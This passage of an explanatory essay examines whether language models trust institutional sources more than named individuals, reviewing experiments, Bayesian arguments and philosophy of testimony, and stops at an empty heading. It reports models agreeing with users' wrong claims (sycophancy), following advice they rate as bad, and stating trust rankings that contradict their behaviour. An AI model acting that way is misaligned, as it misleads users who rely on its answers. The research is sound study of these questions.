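# Do language models treat claims from institutions differently from claims by accountable individuals?

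## What the question asks and what can be observed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions using what they retained from training and the text in the prompt, which may include search results, pasted articles or an email that a user forwards. Claims in a prompt usually come with the name of a source, such as a ministry or a doctor. Researchers have begun to measure how much the name alone changes a model's answer. Some of that work bears on the narrower question of whether it matters that the source is an organisation or a person who is accountable for what they said.

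Take an invented claim about an invented town, in three versions:

- Inspectors found cracks in two cables of the Halvern footbridge.
- The Halvern Bridge Authority reports that inspectors found cracks in two cables of the Halvern footbridge.
- Marta Ilves, chief inspector at the Halvern Bridge Authority, reports over her own signature that inspectors found cracks in two cables of the Halvern footbridge.

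Suppose a user then asks whether the bridge is damaged. Halvern does not exist, so the model cannot have learned anything about its footbridge in training, and the three prompts give the same facts about the cables. Any systematic difference in the answers therefore comes from the attribution, or from the extra words an attribution needs, which a careful experiment has to control for. The difference could be obvious. For example, the model might simply say yes when the authority makes the claim, but when Ilves makes it, say that one inspector has claimed this and nobody has confirmed it. More likely, the difference would show only over many trials, with perhaps 90 yeses in 100 for one version and 80 for the other.

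The third version also doesn't fully separate the individual from the institution. Ilves is a person, but she holds an office and the authority backs her. If her version did better, nobody could tell from these prompts whether the reason was her name, her job or her signature.

### Institutions, persons and the cost of being wrong

The *source* is whoever the text credits with the claim. An *institution* is an organisation that speaks under its own name, such as an agency, a newspaper, a journal or a university. An *identified person* is a human source whom the text names. "A professor" or a pseudonym does not qualify, because a reader could not find out who is speaking. An *accountable individual* is an identified person whom others can question about the claim and who faces consequences if it proves false.

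A person can be named without being accountable. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 language models settle contradictions between sources. They invented their human sources by combining common American first names and surnames, excluding any combination that had a Wikipedia page. The prompt therefore names someone like "Matthew Chen", who has no employer or office and, as far as a reader can tell, nothing to lose if the claim is false.

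Speakers can face several kinds of consequences for their claims. *How online misinformation works*, a 2025 paper on costly signalling, focuses on how the prospect of gaining or losing reputation gives speakers a reason to be reliable. It also notes that people punish lies and honest mistakes differently. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), a theoretical study of strategic communication, the incentive comes from formal penalties, such as fines for misstated financial information and sanctions for perjury.

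Institutions, like individuals, can face consequences for false claims. A company can face a fine for false accounts. A newspaper can lose a libel suit, and if it has a corrections policy, it must also admit its errors in print. Courts and legislatures can make an agency answer for bad figures. But many identified people risk nothing, such as a passer-by whom a reporter quotes once and never meets again.

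Comparing an institution with an accountable individual changes only the kind of source if the institution is also liable for its claims. If it isn't, the comparison changes accountability too. Most prompts don't specify whether the institution is liable. When a model accepts a registry's claim over Matthew Chen's, it could be because the registry is an organisation, or because text about registries usually describes bodies that are accountable for their records. Equal treatment would also be hard to interpret, since a preference for organisations and a preference for accountable speakers could cancel out. Separating these effects requires an experiment that varies the kind of source and its accountability independently.

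### Source, subject and requester

A person named in a prompt is not always the source of a claim. Schuster and colleagues print a test prompt with two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim. The tables disagree about her date of birth, which the model has to supply, and the heading of one gives the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights as its source. The registry is a source, but Sarah Kim is the *subject*, the person the claim is about, so her name is not evidence of how models treat named people who make claims. Confusing these roles can spoil an experiment, because a model may decline to repeat an allegation about Sarah Kim no matter who made it, and an experimenter could record that refusal as distrust of the accuser.

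The *requester*, the person who types the question, is harder to separate from the source, because requesters often make claims of their own. Someone who writes "I am a bridge inspector and I found cracks" is both requester and source. Agreeing with such a user may be *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken view more than the evidence warrants. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that deference to a source and agreement with the user are not interchangeable, and its prompts show how to separate them. In one pair of prompts, the same wrong answer comes either from "a verified expert source" or from a user who claims to be an expert. In a second pair, the sentence stating the wrong answer is also identical, and only the line identifying the speaker changes.

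A model might go along with a claim because the person who made it will read the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with four recent commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They gave each model multiple-choice questions along with the user's endorsement of a wrong option. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. In both conditions, they also told it that its score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

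The same null result would appear if the models had ignored the instructions about who was reading. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added comprehension questions and a side task in which the choice with the highest payoff depended on whether the user would receive the response. Their finding covers only one-letter answers to factual questions, so there could still be an audience effect in ordinary conversation, where a model can soften its wording. The finding does suggest that a model treats a requester's claim largely as information, much as it would treat a third party's claim. The question about institutions and individuals concerns claims by third parties.

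### Acceptance, hedging and refusal

A model *accepts* a claim when it answers as if the claim were true. It *hedges* when it repeats the claim with less commitment, for instance by adding "according to the authority" or "reportedly", or by stating a doubt. It *refuses* when it declines to repeat the claim, assess it or act on it. It *abstains* when it picks an option such as "can't be answered", which many experiments offer among the choices. Abstention differs from refusal because the experimenter has invited it.

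These outcomes can overlap, and acceptance comes in degrees. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had models read a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, then asked for a single estimate. In one case, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, with an impossibly narrow margin of error, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning described the margin as suspicious, but the model still gave the analyst's figure heavy weight and settled on 52 to 55%.

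Pradhan and Goley score such answers by how far the estimate has travelled from the other sources toward the one under study:

(estimate − average of the others) / (the source's figure − average of the others)

A score of 0 means that the model stayed with the others, and 1 means that it adopted the source's figure. By that formula, the model in this example moved between 82 and 91 percent of the way to a figure it had just called suspicious. This case would count as hedging in a study based on expressions of doubt, but as nearly full acceptance in one based only on the estimate.

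The answers a model can choose from also limit what an experimenter can observe. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged claims about invented people that had appeared in invented news outlets. One condition showed three copies of a false report, with a note that all three came from a single source. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between True and False, it answered False for 90 percent of the claims and gave no verdict on the rest. When the experimenters allowed Unsure as a third answer, it chose Unsure for every claim that carried the note. Its False answers had apparently reflected uncertainty. An experiment on institutions and individuals that offered only two answers could likewise record doubt as disbelief.

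### Probabilities and written answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a question ends with options A and B, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" without letting the model write anything. Alternatively, the researcher can let the model write and then classify the text.

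Schuster and colleagues use the probabilities. They show the model two contradictory tables without sources and record the probability of answer A, after rescaling so that A and B add up to 1. Then they attach a source to each table and record it again. Their measure, *source preference*, is the difference:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives the registry's date a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a label and 0.75 when both do. The source preference is the difference, 0.20 in the registry's favour. Subtracting the first probability accounts for the fact that a model may favour that date for reasons unrelated to its source. Many models also favour answers in a certain position, so the experimenters run every prompt with the tables in both orders and average the results.

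Probabilities reveal shifts too small to change the final answer, and measuring them gives the same result each time. But the rescaling discards any probability that the model had placed on opening with "I can't verify", so this method can't detect hedging or refusal. Those two outcomes appear only in written answers, which are what users see. A study that wants all three outcomes needs to measure both probabilities and written answers, or at least say which one it used.

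Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor substitute for observing which claim it adopts when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues also asked models questions such as which of two sources is more trustworthy, and compared the answers with what the same models did when the sources contradicted each other. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, it pointed significantly the opposite way.

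### Where the claims come from and what to compare them with

Sarah Kim's two birth dates are a *knowledge conflict*, meaning two pieces of information that cannot both be true. Both may be in the prompt, as hers are, or one may be in the prompt and contradict what the model learned in training. Conflicts are common because many assistants use *retrieval*, in which software searches documents or the web and adds the results to the prompt before the model answers. The results come from different sources, and nobody has checked that they agree.

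The natural comparison for measuring the effect of a named source is the *unattributed baseline*, the model's response to the same claim with no source given. Without it, an experiment can show that a model accepts a claim more readily from an agency than from a person, but not whether naming the agency raised acceptance or naming the person lowered it.

Some control conditions in the literature are not baselines in this sense. Shapira and colleagues compare their sourced claims with a version of the question that contains no claim, so their measurements combine the effect of the claim itself with the effect of its source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* does include a condition that presents the claim without a source.

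Even a comparison with an unattributed claim depends on how the experimenter presents the missing source. In their main comparison, Schuster and colleagues labelled the unattributed table "No source available", and all 13 models favoured the table that had a source, even when that source was a stranger or a social media account. When they removed the label and the mention of sources in the instructions, almost all the models still favoured tables from institutions, though less strongly, and the effect of naming an individual varied from model to model. Whether naming a person helps a claim therefore depends partly on whether the unattributed claim is labelled as having no source, and ordinary text seldom includes such a label.

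A baseline can also sound too certain. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models new information, introduced with either "you learned" or "someone said", and asked for the probability of a related statement before and after. In 13 of 15 test configurations, the hearsay version moved the estimate less, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. That gap is between an anonymous report and a claim that the prompt presents as fact. A claim that appears in a document without any introduction may have an effect somewhere between the two.

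### Which comparisons exist

Several studies compare kinds of source directly. Schuster and colleagues found that models rank sources in a fairly stable order, with government agencies above newspapers and both above individuals. Shapira and colleagues compare textbooks and reference guides with an unnamed "professor who teaches this subject". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) attributes the same answers to human experts, friends or other language models, but includes no institutions.

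In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026) ran 670,000 trials on 13 models and found that a source's popularity affected answers more than its reliability did, though both effects were small. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives fictional informants identical track records, which shows that experimenters can hold reliability constant while changing who is speaking.

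No published experiment seems to keep the kind of source fixed and change only its accountability, meaning whether it faces consequences for an error. Schuster and colleagues come close when they compare social media accounts that look like real names (@Joshua_Reyes) with accounts that do not (@GrantedMortal7505), but this changes how identifiable the speaker is and puts nothing at stake for either. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies motive, which concerns what a speaker stands to gain from being believed. A speaker with much to gain may or may not have anything to lose if the claim turns out to be false.

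## Reasons to expect a difference, and when one is justified

Accountability should change what a model accepts only if it changes how strong a source's claims are as evidence. We can use probability theory to measure that strength and to identify when it would be a mistake to treat an institution and a person differently.

### What a source's word is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the Halvern footbridge has cracked cables, and a source then reports cracks. Let r be the probability that the source is right about a yes-or-no claim of this kind. If the cables are cracked, the source reports it with probability r. If they are sound, the source wrongly reports cracks with probability 1 − r. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

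new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

A 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4. A source that is right 90 percent of the time multiplies those odds by 9, which gives 9 to 4, or about 69 percent. A source that is right 70 percent of the time raises the chance only to about 37 percent, and one that is right half the time leaves it at 20 percent.

The formula contains no term for the kind of source. If the Halvern Bridge Authority and its chief inspector, Marta Ilves, are equally reliable about cables, the reader should be equally confident in a report from either. Her name, her signature and the penalty she would face for a false report matter only as evidence of how reliable she is.

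Reliability here has to mean reliability about this kind of claim, in this direction. The formula assumes that a source errs equally often either way, which is often untrue of real sources. Suppose an authority is so wary of false alarms that it announces cracks in only half the cases where they exist, and in just 1 percent of the cases where the cables are sound. If one bridge in five has cracks, the authority is right about 89 percent of the time overall, much like the 90 percent source above. But its announcement of cracks multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the reader's probability that the bridge has cracks from 20 percent to about 93 percent.

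Accountability can also make a claim weaker evidence. Suppose an inspector will lose her job if she misses a real crack but suffers nothing if she reports one that isn't there. She may report cracks on 99 percent of damaged bridges and 30 percent of sound ones. Her report would then raise the probability that a bridge is damaged to only about 45 percent. So the reader needs to know which errors a source is penalized for.

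Often the reader knows nothing about the source except a name. Suppose half the people who might be named in a text as "Matthew Chen" are right 95 percent of the time, and the other half guess and are right 50 percent of the time. For a single claim, the reader should treat Chen as the average of the two groups, right 72.5 percent of the time. A model could therefore be reasoning well when it gives Chen's claim less weight than a civil registry's, even if this particular Chen is as careful as any registrar.

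### The case for the person who answers for a claim

Some philosophers think that evidence of reliability leaves out what is special about being told something. On the *assurance view* of testimony, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and this gives the listener a reason to believe it. Richard Moran set out an influential version in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), which distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. In a passage quoted in *Understanding that We’re Getting Told*, he describes the speaker as "presenting himself as accountable for the truth of P", where P is the claim.

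The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses a fingerprint to contrast assurance with ordinary evidence. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop shows that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it, while an assurance counts in favour of a claim only because the speaker intends it to. Edward Hinchman, another defender of the view, describes telling as an invitation to trust.

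The main argument for the view comes from how people respond to a challenge. In an example from Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony*, a friend called Frost tells someone that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and that person believes it. If a third person doubts it, the believer can cite Frost instead of searching the shelves, and Frost then has to produce the reasons. Philosophers call this passing the buck.

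Passing the buck could also make testimony more accurate, which would justify more acceptance under the Bayesian benchmark as well as the assurance view. Frost knows that others may come back to him with challenges, so he takes care to say only what he can support. The listener knows that Frost is aware of this, and so has reason to consider him more reliable. For the same reason, a notice signed by Ilves might justify more acceptance than an unsigned one.

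However, a threat of blame does little when nobody is likely to discover the error. Townsend (2021), in *The Epistemology of Collective Testimony*, compares testifiers to drivers, who are answerable for speeding but still speed when they don't expect to be caught. One reply, from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, is that a speaker who misleads a listener betrays that listener, whereas a speeding driver betrays nobody in particular, and that people work harder to avoid a charge of betrayal. Townsend treats this as an empirical question and supports the reply with studies in which people who had made promises or pledges were more likely to follow a medical treatment, buy healthier food or recycle. Those studies measured whether people did what they had promised, not whether what they said was true.

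Nickel worries about cases where the assurance looks excellent but the claim is false. Colleagues and doctoral students of the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel believed what he told them about his research until 2011, when it emerged that much of his work rested on fraudulent data. He had the training and a reputation to lose. Journals had also vetted his papers, so the case counts as much against trusting institutional checks as against trusting an accountable individual.

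Another objection is directly relevant to language models, because they usually read statements addressed to someone else. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Jennifer Lackey, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger, Evelyn, overhears. Evelyn has the same background knowledge as you, but your friend hasn't invited her to trust them. It is hard to see why her belief should be less justified than yours. If it isn't, your friend's assurance adds no justification beyond the evidence that you and Evelyn both got from hearing the statement.

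Defenders can answer that you, unlike Evelyn, are entitled to go back to the friend and complain. Nickel suspects that this restriction has more to do with privacy than with knowledge. Townsend allows that a speaker can address the general public, so a user who pastes a press statement into a chatbot may be among the people addressed. A user who pastes in a forwarded private email is closer to Evelyn's situation.

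Being the addressee can still matter because a good speaker adjusts to the listener. In Nickel's example, Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are safe to eat, and Serena assures him that they are. If Henrik has just had food poisoning, his standard for "safe" may be stricter than Serena's, and if she is considerate, she will apply his. A model reading Serena's message for a different user can't assume that she applied that user's standard.

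This gives a model a reason to name an accountable person, but no reason to accept that person's claim more readily than an equally reliable institution's. If the model writes "according to Marta Ilves, the chief inspector", the user knows whom to question, which is useful however confident the model is. A study that counts every attribution as hedging would misclassify such an answer as expressing doubt.

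### What an institution adds

An institution can have several people check a claim before publishing it. If an inspector is wrong 10 percent of the time and a reviewer corrects half of her errors without adding any, the published report is right 95 percent of the time. A reader who initially thought the claim had a 20 percent chance of being true would raise that to about 83 percent after reading the report, compared with 69 percent after hearing from the inspector alone. The gain disappears if the reviewer works from the same faulty photographs and makes the same mistakes.

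Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes science as a network built on such checks. No single check has to be perfect, because a later one can catch what an earlier one missed. Institutions also keep records and outlast their staff. A reader can compare this year's inspection with last year's, and can still ask someone about it after the inspector has retired.

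Dividing the work lets an institution report things that none of its members could vouch for alone. Townsend imagines the Norwegian Police Service asking three experts to judge a terrorist threat, one deciding whether it is serious, another whether it is credible, and the third whether it is imminent. The service announces that it is all three. No officer need believe the whole statement, since the experts may privately disagree with each other's judgments, yet the public seems entitled to believe it. But the chance of an error grows with the number of judgments. If each expert is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 percent of the time.

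An institution's publications may also reflect aims other than accuracy. In 1956, geneticists on a US National Academies panel assessing the risks of radiation disagreed substantially. They negotiated a report they could all sign, and left the disagreement out. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen regards the report as a model case of group testimony, because the panel settled on a view and then expressed it.

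Townsend objects that a group can settle on a view for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. In another of his examples, the police service faces budget cuts, and its leaders agree to treat a doubtful threat as real because alarming the public would save their funding. On the theory of group belief that Tollefsen seems to assume, the service sincerely holds this view, but the public still has no good reason to share it.

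Lackey avoids the problem by looking at the statement instead of the belief behind it. She argues that a group's testimony deserves belief when the statement is reliable, for instance because the people who speak for the group have tended to say true things. Her account is the closest of the philosophical accounts to the Bayesian benchmark. Townsend objects that it treats testimony like an instrument reading and leaves out the trust between speaker and listener. That omission may not matter much to a reader who only wants to know whether the bridge is damaged.

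### Whether a group can assert or lie

Lackey holds that a group can assert what no member asserts and lie when no member lies, according to a review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Her reason is that people can authorise someone else to speak for them, but not to believe for them. If only individuals could make assertions, every institutional claim would be some person's claim, and comparing the two kinds of source would amount to comparing named speakers with unnamed ones.

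Lackey's critics mostly dispute where the boundaries lie. *Group Assertions and Group Lies* holds that a group asserts something only if it explicitly commits to it by presenting it as true. This requirement would separate an agency's false statement from a misleading hint, which Lackey's account allegedly can't do. *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) raises the concern that her account as a whole could let groups escape both the charge of lying and the responsibility she wants them to bear.

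When the head of the Norwegian Police Service announces a threat at a press conference, Townsend attributes the statement to the service. The head may have no opinion of her own about it. An experimental prompt that quotes her by name therefore mixes person and institution, as Ilves's signed report does, unless it makes clear that she speaks for herself.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an institution can give the same kind of assurance as a person. Fricker thinks it can. She says that if a government committee reports on the safety of food additives and its members turn out to have taken bribes, the committee has betrayed every citizen who believed the report. Katherine Hawley doubts that groups can invite trust in this way, and suggests judging them by whether their internal procedures tend to produce true statements. If Fricker is right, accountability gives individuals no special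 advantage over institutions. Even if Hawley is right and people do relate to the two differently, that would justify accepting one's claims more readily only if they were more often correct.

### How people respond to sources

People respond strongly to the name on a text. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read identical articles under different names. One article discussed whether atomic submarines were feasible. Some students saw it under the name of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and others under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The article changed more minds under Oppenheimer's name.

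Here an individual was more persuasive than an institution, but we can infer almost nothing from this about individuals and institutions in general, because Oppenheimer was a famous American expert on atomic energy and *Pravda* was the organ of a hostile government. When the researchers tested the students again about four weeks later, the advantage of the credible sources had largely disappeared. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students remembered the content of the articles but no longer associated it with its source.

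Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of such research in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004). More credible sources usually persuaded people better, but a less credible source could do as well or better when the audience already leaned toward the message. Researchers in this tradition usually treat credibility as a combination of expertise and trustworthiness. Both qualities are distinct from whether the source is an organisation or a person, and most of the experiments varied them without isolating that difference.

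Dan Sperber and colleagues offered an explanation for this behaviour in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). People depend on what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or dishonest, so people have developed ways to check both the speaker and the content. Philosophers disagree about how well these checks work. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites some who conclude from social psychology that people are poor at spotting false testimony, and others who read the evidence more favourably.

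Kubsch divides vigilance into two quantities that are just as useful for describing models. *Sensitivity* is how well someone tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the *criterion* is how readily they trust claims in general. If adding an agency's name leads a model to accept more true claims and fewer false ones, its sensitivity has increased. If the model accepts more of both, only its criterion has shifted, toward more trust.

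Recognising a bad source is also a different ability from ignoring it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) found that models could tell good advice from bad when asked to estimate its value, but followed bad advice while carrying out tasks.

### How training could produce a difference

Models learn to predict text, and writers treat institutions and individuals differently. A reporter tends to write that the statistics office "reported" a figure and that a resident "claimed" to have seen something. Later passages often rely on the office's figure but not on the resident's claim. A model that predicts such text well would learn this pattern, which would partly reflect real differences in accuracy and partly reflect journalistic conventions, including caution about libel.

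Training could also teach a model to learn more from some sources than from others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by attaching random strings of characters to statements. In the first round of training, one string marked statements that helped the models answer questions correctly, and another marked statements that didn't. In the second round, the models made more use of new statements that carried the first string. Since the strings had no meaning of their own, the models must have learned which one marked helpful statements.

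An agency's name or a web address could work in the same way. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on synthetic data that mixed informative text with junk. When they put a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of the informative documents, the models stored much more of those documents' content.

Both studies concern what a model retains from training, which is different from whether it accepts a claim in a prompt, although the same associations could influence both. The labels marked usefulness or density of information and did not contrast organisations with people. The results make it plausible that a model could learn to favour institutional names, but they don't show that any commercial model has done so.

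After the initial training, developers usually adjust a model toward answers that human raters, or other models standing in for them, prefer. Raters may like answers that cite official bodies. They may also reward caution about named private individuals, since false statements can harm them. A model could then become cautious about claims made by individuals as well as claims about them. This is conjecture, but it can be tested, because developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish a version from before this stage. If that version already favours institutions, preference training can't be the whole cause.

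The developers' rules offer little guidance on this question. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells the model to use judgment about material such as documents and search results. The model may reasonably trust an established programming tool but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI gives quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default. That rule concerns whose instructions a model should follow, so a model can refuse to follow instructions on a bridge authority's web page and still believe what the page reports about the bridge. Neither company tells its models in these passages to prefer an organisation's word to a person's.

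### Warranted updating or authority bias

Suppose an experiment finds that models accept the Halvern Bridge Authority's claim more often than Marta Ilves's. One possible explanation is that the models have learned from a great deal of text that public bodies are right more often than individuals. When a prompt gives only a name, that average is the best information available, so the models would be right to use it. It applies even to an authority that doesn't exist, because a reader can tell from the name what sort of body it would be.

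Some philosophers would defend even a very large effect. Linda Zagzebski argues that when a genuine authority testifies to something, that testimony replaces one's other reasons for or against the claim. On her view, a model would sometimes be right to set aside contrary evidence in the prompt because an agency had made the claim. Lackey objects that this rule could justify a churchgoer in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inferior to men. On the Bayesian benchmark, too, an authority's testimony adds to the other evidence rather than replacing it.

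The other reading is authority bias, in which the model gives a name more weight than the source's reliability supports. Almost everything a language model learns about the world comes from text written by people and organisations. To learn that agencies are accurate, it has to compare their statements with other statements, many of which repeat the agencies. Philosophers have long raised a similar problem about people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, you check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, but eventually you have to rely on Alice again. A model could therefore treat wide repetition as if it were accuracy, and give weight to an agency's claims because the agency is prominent. Its answers would still look like sound updating whenever the agency was correct.

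Accuracy on ordinary questions can't distinguish these readings, since both predict that the model will favour agencies and that agencies will often be right. A better test gives the model a track record for each source. Suppose a model starts out trusting the authority as if it had seen 18 of its 20 previous claims hold up, and Ilves as if it had seen 6 of 10 hold up. The prompt then gives each of them a record of 9 correct inspections out of 10. The combined record is 27 of 30 for the authority, or 90 percent, and 15 of 20 for Ilves, or 75 percent, so a gap is still justified. If the prompt instead gives each a record of 900 correct inspections out of 1,000, the estimates become 90.0 and 89.7 percent, and the gap should nearly disappear.

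A model that updates properly will treat the two sources more alike as their equal records grow longer, and it will come to prefer Ilves if her record is clearly better. If a model's preference for the authority stayed the same size however long the records were, that would be evidence of authority bias, provided the model had read and understood the figures. Experiments that state a source's reliability outright use the same logic.

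Once a long record has established how often Ilves is right, learning that she could lose her licence over a false report should barely change how much a reader trusts her, provided she faced the same penalty when she made the earlier reports. In that case, her record already reflects the care she takes. If she had nothing at stake when she made those reports, the penalty is new information, and a careful reader could reasonably trust her more than her record alone would suggest.

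## Experiments in which an institution and a person contradict each other

To find out which kind of source a model favours, researchers can have an institution and a person contradict each other about a fact the model can't check. Schuster and colleagues did this in the closest test published so far, which appeared in the proceedings of the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their sources disagree about invented people, buildings and companies, so nothing a model learned in training supports either side.

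### The conflicts and the sources

The facts come from NeoQA, an existing collection of invented entities with ordinary attributes such as birth dates, headquarters and prices. Schuster and colleagues used 373 of these entities, including people, buildings, products and events. For each attribute, they created alternative values meant to be as plausible as the original. They moved exact dates by up to a year and most other numbers by up to 20 percent, drew eye colours from a list, and had the language model Qwen2.5-72B suggest new professions. One researcher read all the alternatives and removed the highly implausible ones, such as a marriage for a child. This gave them 7,440 pairs of tables, and the two tables in each pair differ in only one value.

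As a check, they showed the models some pairs without sources. The models chose the altered value between 48.7 and 53.6 percent of the time, so neither version was noticeably easier to believe.

The sources are also invented. The researchers created newspaper names by taking common patterns from real American papers, such as "The ___ Herald", and filling in fictional places. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the names of government agencies to suit each type of entity, so that, for example, a civil registry reports on people. The individuals were either people with common American names or social media users with random handles. The models correctly identified the kind of source from its name at least 98 percent of the time.

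The 13 models come from four open-weight families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Google's Gemma 3. They range from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model received every pair in both orders, which makes 14,880 prompts for a comparison between two kinds of source.

A model that always chose the second table would have no measurable source preference. Among the 13 models, those with a stronger position bias (a lean toward the first or the second table) tended to have weaker source preferences, with a correlation of −0.4. The researchers conclude that their estimates of source preference are probably too low.

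### The size of a preference

Source preference is the change in an answer's probability when sources are added. Suppose a model sees two unattributed claims about when Sarah Kim was born, October 1986 and August 1987, and gives the October date a probability of 0.60. If attributing the October date to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the August date to Matthew Chen raises that probability to 0.72, the source preference is 12 percentage points in the registry's favour. If the probability instead falls to 0.48, the preference is 12 percentage points in Chen's favour.

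The 12-point rise takes the odds on the October date from 1.5 to about 2.57, so adding the two names multiplies the odds by about 1.7. By Bayes' rule, a careful reader would shift that far if they believed the registry was right 80 percent of the time and Chen 70 percent. If we can read a model's probabilities as degrees of belief, that would be a fairly modest difference in trust.

The same difference in trust can produce a much smaller score. If the model had started at 0.95, perhaps because it leans toward the first table, multiplying the odds by 1.7 would have taken it only to 0.97, a preference of 2 points. This could partly explain why models with a strong position bias seem less affected by sources. A model with a preference of 12 points therefore doesn't necessarily trust institutions more than a model with a preference of 6.

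An average can also hide how many answers change. A 12-point shift in every pair and a 60-point shift in only a fifth of the pairs both average 12 points, but the 60-point shifts would change many more of the answers that users see.

### The ranking

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. No model's preferences were circular. Any model that favoured agencies over newspapers and newspapers over persons, for example, also favoured agencies over persons. Schuster and colleagues measured agreement between the models' rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and got 0.74. When they combined the 13 rankings with a voting procedure, government agencies came first, newspapers came second, and persons and social media users tied for last.

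Small changes to the prompt did not alter this combined order. W stayed between 0.71 and 0.83 when the researchers replaced the answer letters with numbers, reworded the instruction, and removed most mentions of sources. Individual models were less stable. After the rewording, which barely altered the meaning, only 9 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

Some of the preferences are also small. Gemma-3-4B favoured agencies over social media users by 3.4 points, but favoured an agency's table over one labelled "No source available" by 29.6 points. Whether a claim had a source affected that model's preference far more than whether the source was an institution.

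Personal details about individuals had weak effects. Most models slightly preferred "Prof. Evan Mason" to "Mr. Jared Baker", women to men, and older people to younger ones. The researchers had expected the models to prefer men, because earlier studies had found that human audiences consider men more credible.

The small effect of titles is weak evidence that these models give little weight to expertise in general, because being a professor doesn't help anyone know Sarah Kim's date of birth, and a sensible reader would also give the title little weight. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* found that models moved much further toward an answer when it came from human experts than when the same answer came from friends, which suggests that expertise can matter a good deal when the prompt makes it relevant.

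Popularity had a more consistent effect. All 13 models tended to side with newspapers that had a larger circulation and with accounts that had more followers. To check that the models weren't just favoring large numbers, Schuster and colleagues presented the same numbers as article IDs, and the preference disappeared. Some of the institutions' advantage over individuals could therefore come from prominence, since the name of a government agency suggests a body that many people know and use, unlike a name such as "Matthew Chen".

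### The option to abstain

In the main experiment, the models had to choose one of the two values. The researchers also ran a version with a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models gave this option less than half of their probability, and the three Gemma models gave it between 1.3 and 20 percent. The models' preferences between kinds of source persisted.

Such low figures are surprising for the pairs without sources. When two unattributed tables give different birth dates for the same woman and nothing else distinguishes them, "Can't be answered" is the best answer. A model that seldom chooses it is usually picking a date without any basis. Its preference for agencies may then reflect how it breaks ties, which is weaker evidence of trust than the same preference in a model that abstains when it has no grounds to choose.

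Other models often abstain under other conditions. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* offered Unsure as an answer and backed each false claim with a single news report. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the report, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose Unsure for 89 percent of the claims and Microsoft's phi4 for 68 percent. If a model like that read the two tables about Sarah Kim, it might choose neither date in most cases. A source preference computed only from the probabilities of the two dates would then describe a small part of its behaviour.

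### Asking which source is more credible

Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible. They made 15 comparisons between sources for each model, and in 38 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one its behaviour showed. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 pairs of names and attached one of 20 questions, such as "Who should one believe more?", without any tables or facts in dispute.

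The reversals tended to occur where a model had behaved differently from the others. For example, only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B had sided with younger people over older ones when the tables conflicted. When asked whom they found more credible, both switched to the older people. Agreement between models (Kendall's W) rose from 0.59 in behaviour to 0.77 in the direct answers.

The models plausibly answer the direct question with a conventional view of who deserves trust, which they all picked up from similar text but don't apply consistently when they answer other questions. If so, a developer who tested a model by asking whom it trusts would find a clearer and more conventional ranking than users encounter. However, the 38 reversals don't mean that the ranking of institutions over persons is wrong a fifth of the time, because the 15 comparisons also include age, gender and style of username.

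### Repeating a claim

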